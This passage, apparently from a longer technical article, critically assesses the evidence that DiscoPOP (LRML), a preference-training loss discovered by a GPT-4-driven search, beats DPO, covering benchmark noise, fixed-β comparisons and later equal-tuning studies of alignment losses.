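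However, these standard errors don't include the variation between training runs. After the length correction, the two DPO models differ by 1.92 points, and LRML is 0.05 points ahead of the official one. Lu and colleagues also compared each model with the model it started from. On the length-corrected version of that test, LRML had the best score, 65.18 against 63.34 for their own DPO model, with standard errors of about 0.3. But the official DPO model scored 59.88, so the two DPO training runs differ by about 3.5 points, nearly twice LRML's lead.

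On summaries, DPO scored 0.64 points higher than LRML, a gap well within the error. After correction for length, DPO still led, 82.82 to 81.88, and PADLL's score fell to 76.13. Lu and colleagues report standard errors below 0.001 for these corrected scores. A sample of 694 summaries can't measure a win rate that precisely, so the small gaps between corrected scores are weaker evidence than those errors suggest.

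The best evidence for LRML comes from the film reviews, where Lu and colleagues plotted each model's average reward against its KL divergence from the reference model for six values of β from 0.025 to 1. At the three values up to 0.1, LRML had a higher reward and a lower divergence than DPO. At 0.05 and 0.1, its reward was also slightly higher than those of SLiC, AQFL and PADLL. Plotting the divergence shows whether a higher reward came with a larger departure from the reference model. However, the experiment used only GPT-2, and the averages over ten sets of generated reviews don't measure variation between training runs. The plot also leaves out the three extreme values of β at which LRML failed.

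### Does the shape of the curve predict the score?

On AlpacaEval, losses outside the convex family seem to train better models. The four non-convex losses (AQL, PADLL, AQFL and LRML) win 15 of their 16 pairwise comparisons with the four convex ones (DPO, SLiC, CELL and DBAQL), using Lu and colleagues' own DPO model. The exception is AQL, which loses to DPO by 0.12 points. Of the 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, only two would give the first group 15 or more wins.

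The pattern disappears on summaries, where the non-convex losses win 9 of 16 comparisons, close to an even split. On MT-Bench, the two convex discovered losses average 7.95 and the four non-convex ones average 7.94.

A real effect of non-convexity on AlpacaEval scores would also be hard to explain, because the non-convex losses change training in different ways. PADLL gives less weight to badly ranked pairs, LRML has a dip near zero, and AQFL has a corner at a point that moves with the batch. The convex group is less varied than it looks, since DBAQL is close to DPO whenever the margins in a batch are well spread.

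Extra inputs don't predict the score either. The three discovered losses that use batch statistics scored between 10.68 and 13.63 on AlpacaEval. PFL, which uses the policy's own ranking, came last on both held-out tests, but its code is also missing β, which could explain the result.

### How noisy was the search signal?

An MT-Bench score is the average of 160 grades, two per question. DPO's lead over SLiC in GPT-4's prompt, 7.8875 to 7.88125, therefore equals one grade point on one answer. LRML's lead over DPO totals 4.5 grade points across the 160 answers, and DBAQL's totals 14.5.

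Lu and colleagues did not report repeated runs of the same loss, but four of the scores come from losses that are DPO or almost DPO.

| Run | Difference from DPO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO in the search | None | 7.888 |
| Official DPO model | None, but a separate training run | 7.810 |
| Decaying weights | The two pairs in a batch get weights of 0.47 and 0.53 | 7.872 |
| Logistic margin | x shifted by 0.005 | 7.709 |

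The third loss also halves the overall size of the gradient, but the optimiser cancels most of this effect. The fourth is practically identical to DPO, yet it scored 0.178 lower than DPO. That difference is about twice the 0.091 gap between DPO and the best discovered loss.

These four scores have a mean of 7.82 and a standard deviation of 0.08. With only four values, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.3. Even if it is 0.05, LRML's lead of 0.028 over DPO could easily be noise.

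The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good that loss is. If 100 losses were all as good as DPO, with a mean score of 7.82 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the highest score would be about 8.02 on average. Not all of GPT-4's candidates were as good as DPO. Of the 14 with scores in the published log, only PADLL beat it. But even if only 30 of the roughly 100 candidates were as good as DPO, the expected top score would be about 7.98, which is what DBAQL got.

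DBAQL and AQL scored highest on MT-Bench, the test used in the search, but both scored below DPO on AlpacaEval and on summaries. Such a drop is expected when high scores are due largely to luck. Across the seven losses, the rank correlation between MT-Bench and AlpacaEval is 0.32, and between MT-Bench and summaries it is zero. The correlation between the two held-out tests is higher, at 0.68. PADLL came first on both and PFL last, so the losses probably do differ in quality, even though MT-Bench ranked them poorly.

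Lu and colleagues chose LRML as DiscoPOP after seeing its results on the held-out tests, so those tests also influenced the selection. Alfano and colleagues tuned their own objectives on a simulated robot before moving to language models. They point out that the GPT-4 search instead optimised its loss directly on the final task.

GPT-4 had no estimate of the noise, so it treated small differences in score as meaningful. For example, it built PADLL based on the score of the decaying-weights loss. Feedback can help, since Lu and colleagues found that the search did worse without scores in the image-classification trial. But accuracy over thousands of images is much less noisy than a score based on 160 grades.

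### What happened to candidates outside the margin form

Three scored candidates in the log used information from the log-probabilities that the margin does not capture. The reinforced-margin loss scored 7.525, the adaptive-margin loss 7.519 and the certainty-scaled loss 7.331. Apart from the faulty label smoothing, these were the lowest scores in the run, too far below DPO to be noise if the standard deviation is near 0.08.

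These results are still weak evidence on whether using a loss without the margin form is a bad idea. The adaptive-margin and certainty-scaled losses have faulty gradients, and the search tried the reinforced-margin loss at only one β. That loss's gradient shrinks at a different rate from DPO's, so its best β is probably different.

The model trained with the certainty-scaled loss can still serve as a rough baseline, standing in for a model without preference training. Against that baseline, DPO adds about half a point on MT-Bench, roughly six times the noise. The benchmark can therefore show whether preference training worked, but it is too coarse to separate two losses that both work.

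### Why a fixed β can make a change of scale look like a better loss

Every candidate in the search used β = 0.05, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and two passes over the data. Using the same β doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because stretching a loss curve sideways has the same effect as changing β. If 0.05 isn't the best value for DPO on these data, a candidate can beat DPO just by being a stretched version of DPO's loss.

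Under Tang and colleagues' small-margin approximation, CELL at β = 0.05 initially behaves like DPO at β ≈ 0.083. Comparing them at equal β therefore mixes the effect of CELL's shape with that of a tighter tie to the reference model. The approximation breaks down for LRML because the loss's slope at zero margin has the wrong sign, so only a sweep over β can separate the effects of shape and scale.

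The fixed settings may also have put the candidates at a disadvantage. The recipe came from a DPO model that was among the best of its size on MT-Bench, so its learning rate and β already suited DPO. Any loss that needed different settings was not tested with them.

Tang and colleagues varied β in experiments published before the search. In one, they trained an 11-billion-parameter model to judge summaries and treated its judgements as the truth. They then trained policies with each of the six losses in their table, at several values of β and two learning rates, and tested each policy every 2,000 steps up to 20,000. As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. The peak win rate was about the same for every loss and came at a similar KL divergence.

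The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses, and about 10 for most of the others. The exponential loss had a slightly higher peak than the rest, though Tang and colleagues doubted that the difference was significant. In a second experiment, Google's PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries, and the losses again performed about equally well. Tang and colleagues concluded that choosing the right β seemed to matter more than choosing the loss.

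One of the six losses in these experiments, the Savage loss, is non-convex. Its trade-off between divergence and win rate looked much like that of the convex losses.

Later work shows how much the settings can matter. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) kept the DPO loss fixed and varied only the learning rate and β. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best and worst of 16 combinations were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win about 84 per cent of comparisons with the worst. The best DPO model was only 176 points above the model it started from, and the worst was below it.

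LRML won 13.21 per cent of its AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4, and DPO won 11.23 per cent. On the same scale, this lead is about 32 Elo points, roughly a ninth of that range. The comparison is only rough because the models and judges were different.

Mahadik and colleagues also found that good settings for one dataset or model size did not carry over reliably to another. Lu and colleagues used the same learning rate and β for summarisation as for the chat task, so their summarisation scores may partly reflect how well each loss suited those settings.

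The problem can't be detected from the training loss. According to *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), two DPO runs with different β can have the same loss even though one policy has moved several times further from the reference model, because the loss depends only on the product of β and the margin. With plain gradient descent, the step size depends on β multiplied by the learning rate, so changing β also changes the speed of training. When Mahadik and colleagues picked the settings with the lowest validation loss, the resulting models did poorly on chat benchmarks, averaging 0.62 on a scale from 0 for the best settings to 1 for the worst.

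### Comparisons with equal tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, gave eight hand-designed losses the same tuning budget. For each loss, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates and reported the best result. They mainly used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion, and added mathematics tests on Qwen 2.5 models with up to 14 billion.

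They divide the losses into two kinds. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Pointwise losses push each score towards its own target, so the loss can differ for two pairs with the same score difference. The table gives win rates for the 8-billion-parameter model on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts, and for the 3-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries.

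| Loss | Kind | ArenaHard, 8B | Summaries, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0 | 91.2 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1 | 91.4 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5 | 91.6 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9 | 90.2 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3 | 92.6 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1 | 91.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2 | 91.4 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5 | 87.2 |

DPO and IPO, the two margin losses in this group, have almost identical results, although one curve levels off and the other turns upwards. SimPO and ORPO replace the margin with a different quantity and score about two points higher on ArenaHard, but the confidence intervals are nearly two points either way and overlap. The clearest gap is between the pairwise losses, which average 20.1, and the pointwise losses, which average 15.3. Every pairwise loss scores higher than every pointwise one.

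On summarization, the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses disappears, and a pointwise loss scores highest. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use part of a model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't improve the ranking. The difference would then appear mainly on tasks of medium difficulty, because easy tasks leave capacity to spare and neither kind of loss does well on very hard ones.

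Tuning β often mattered more than the choice among pairwise losses. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, which is the same as setting it to 1. Adding and tuning β raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. ASFT would have appeared to fail at this task without that change, but with it came close to the other losses.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared more losses but did not tune them individually. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, on preference pairs made from school mathematics problems. DPO solved 49.8 per cent of the test problems. After correction for the 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2 per cent.

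The variants that mainly change DPO's curve scored fairly close to DPO. IPO reached 52.4 per cent, conservative DPO 50.7, the hinge 49.9 and FocalPO, whose published form is not convex, 47.0. ORPO and DPOP had the highest averages, at 53.9 and 53.6. Both add a term that raises the probability of the chosen response, which was usually worth imitating in this experiment. Plain supervised training on correct solutions reached 54.4 per cent in a related set of runs, so the extra term may explain much of their lead.

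The experiment was too small to support Li's conclusion that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one percentage point. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and two equally variable losses with five runs each would need to differ by about 6 points to pass the corrected test. A software bug also gave many runs the same data order regardless of their random seed, but Li fixed it, repeated the main comparisons, and got the same ranking.

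SimPO's poor result may be another effect of scale. Li used β = 0.1, while Wu and colleagues used 10 for their SimPO baseline. SimPO's input is an average per token, so it changes little during training. If the gap between the two responses grows from 0 to 1 per token, the pair's weight in the gradient falls only from 0.62 to 0.60 with Li's setting. With β = 10 and the target that Wu and colleagues used for Llama 3, it falls from 0.95 to about 0.001. Li's version therefore keeps training on the pair at nearly the same weight long after the policy has separated the responses. But β = 0.1 also gave the best result of five methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, 85.8 per cent against DPO's 83.9, so the small β can't be the whole explanation.

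Papers that propose a loss usually report larger gains. Wu and colleagues say that their hinge loss, RePO, matched or beat DPO and SimPO on three models. Its length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval were 51.1 per cent for Llama 3 8B and 66.6 per cent for Gemma 2 9B. RePO is convex, so these results don't support using losses outside the convex family.

The strongest evidence for non-convex losses comes from data with many wrong labels. ROPO's sigmoid term beat DPO when 40 per cent of the labels were flipped but not on the original data, and the robot experiments by Alfano and colleagues had similar results. *AutoPref*'s non-convex loss also did well on routing problems, where the labels are never wrong, but it used measured costs that chat data lack.

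### Does anyone use DiscoPOP?

Developers can use DiscoPOP by changing one setting in the DPO trainer of TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, which also offers hinge, IPO and about a dozen other options. The default is still DPO's logistic loss. According to the documentation, DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on film reviews, summarisation and AlpacaEval. The summarisation claim is overstated, since DPO beat DiscoPOP on three of the four measures that Lu and colleagues reported.

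DiscoPOP is available in TRL, but there is little evidence that people train models with it. It is not among Gorbatovski and colleagues' eight losses or Li's twenty, and Mahadik and colleagues used TRL but studied only DPO. The evidence that DiscoPOP trains better models therefore still comes mainly from experiments by the team that discovered it.
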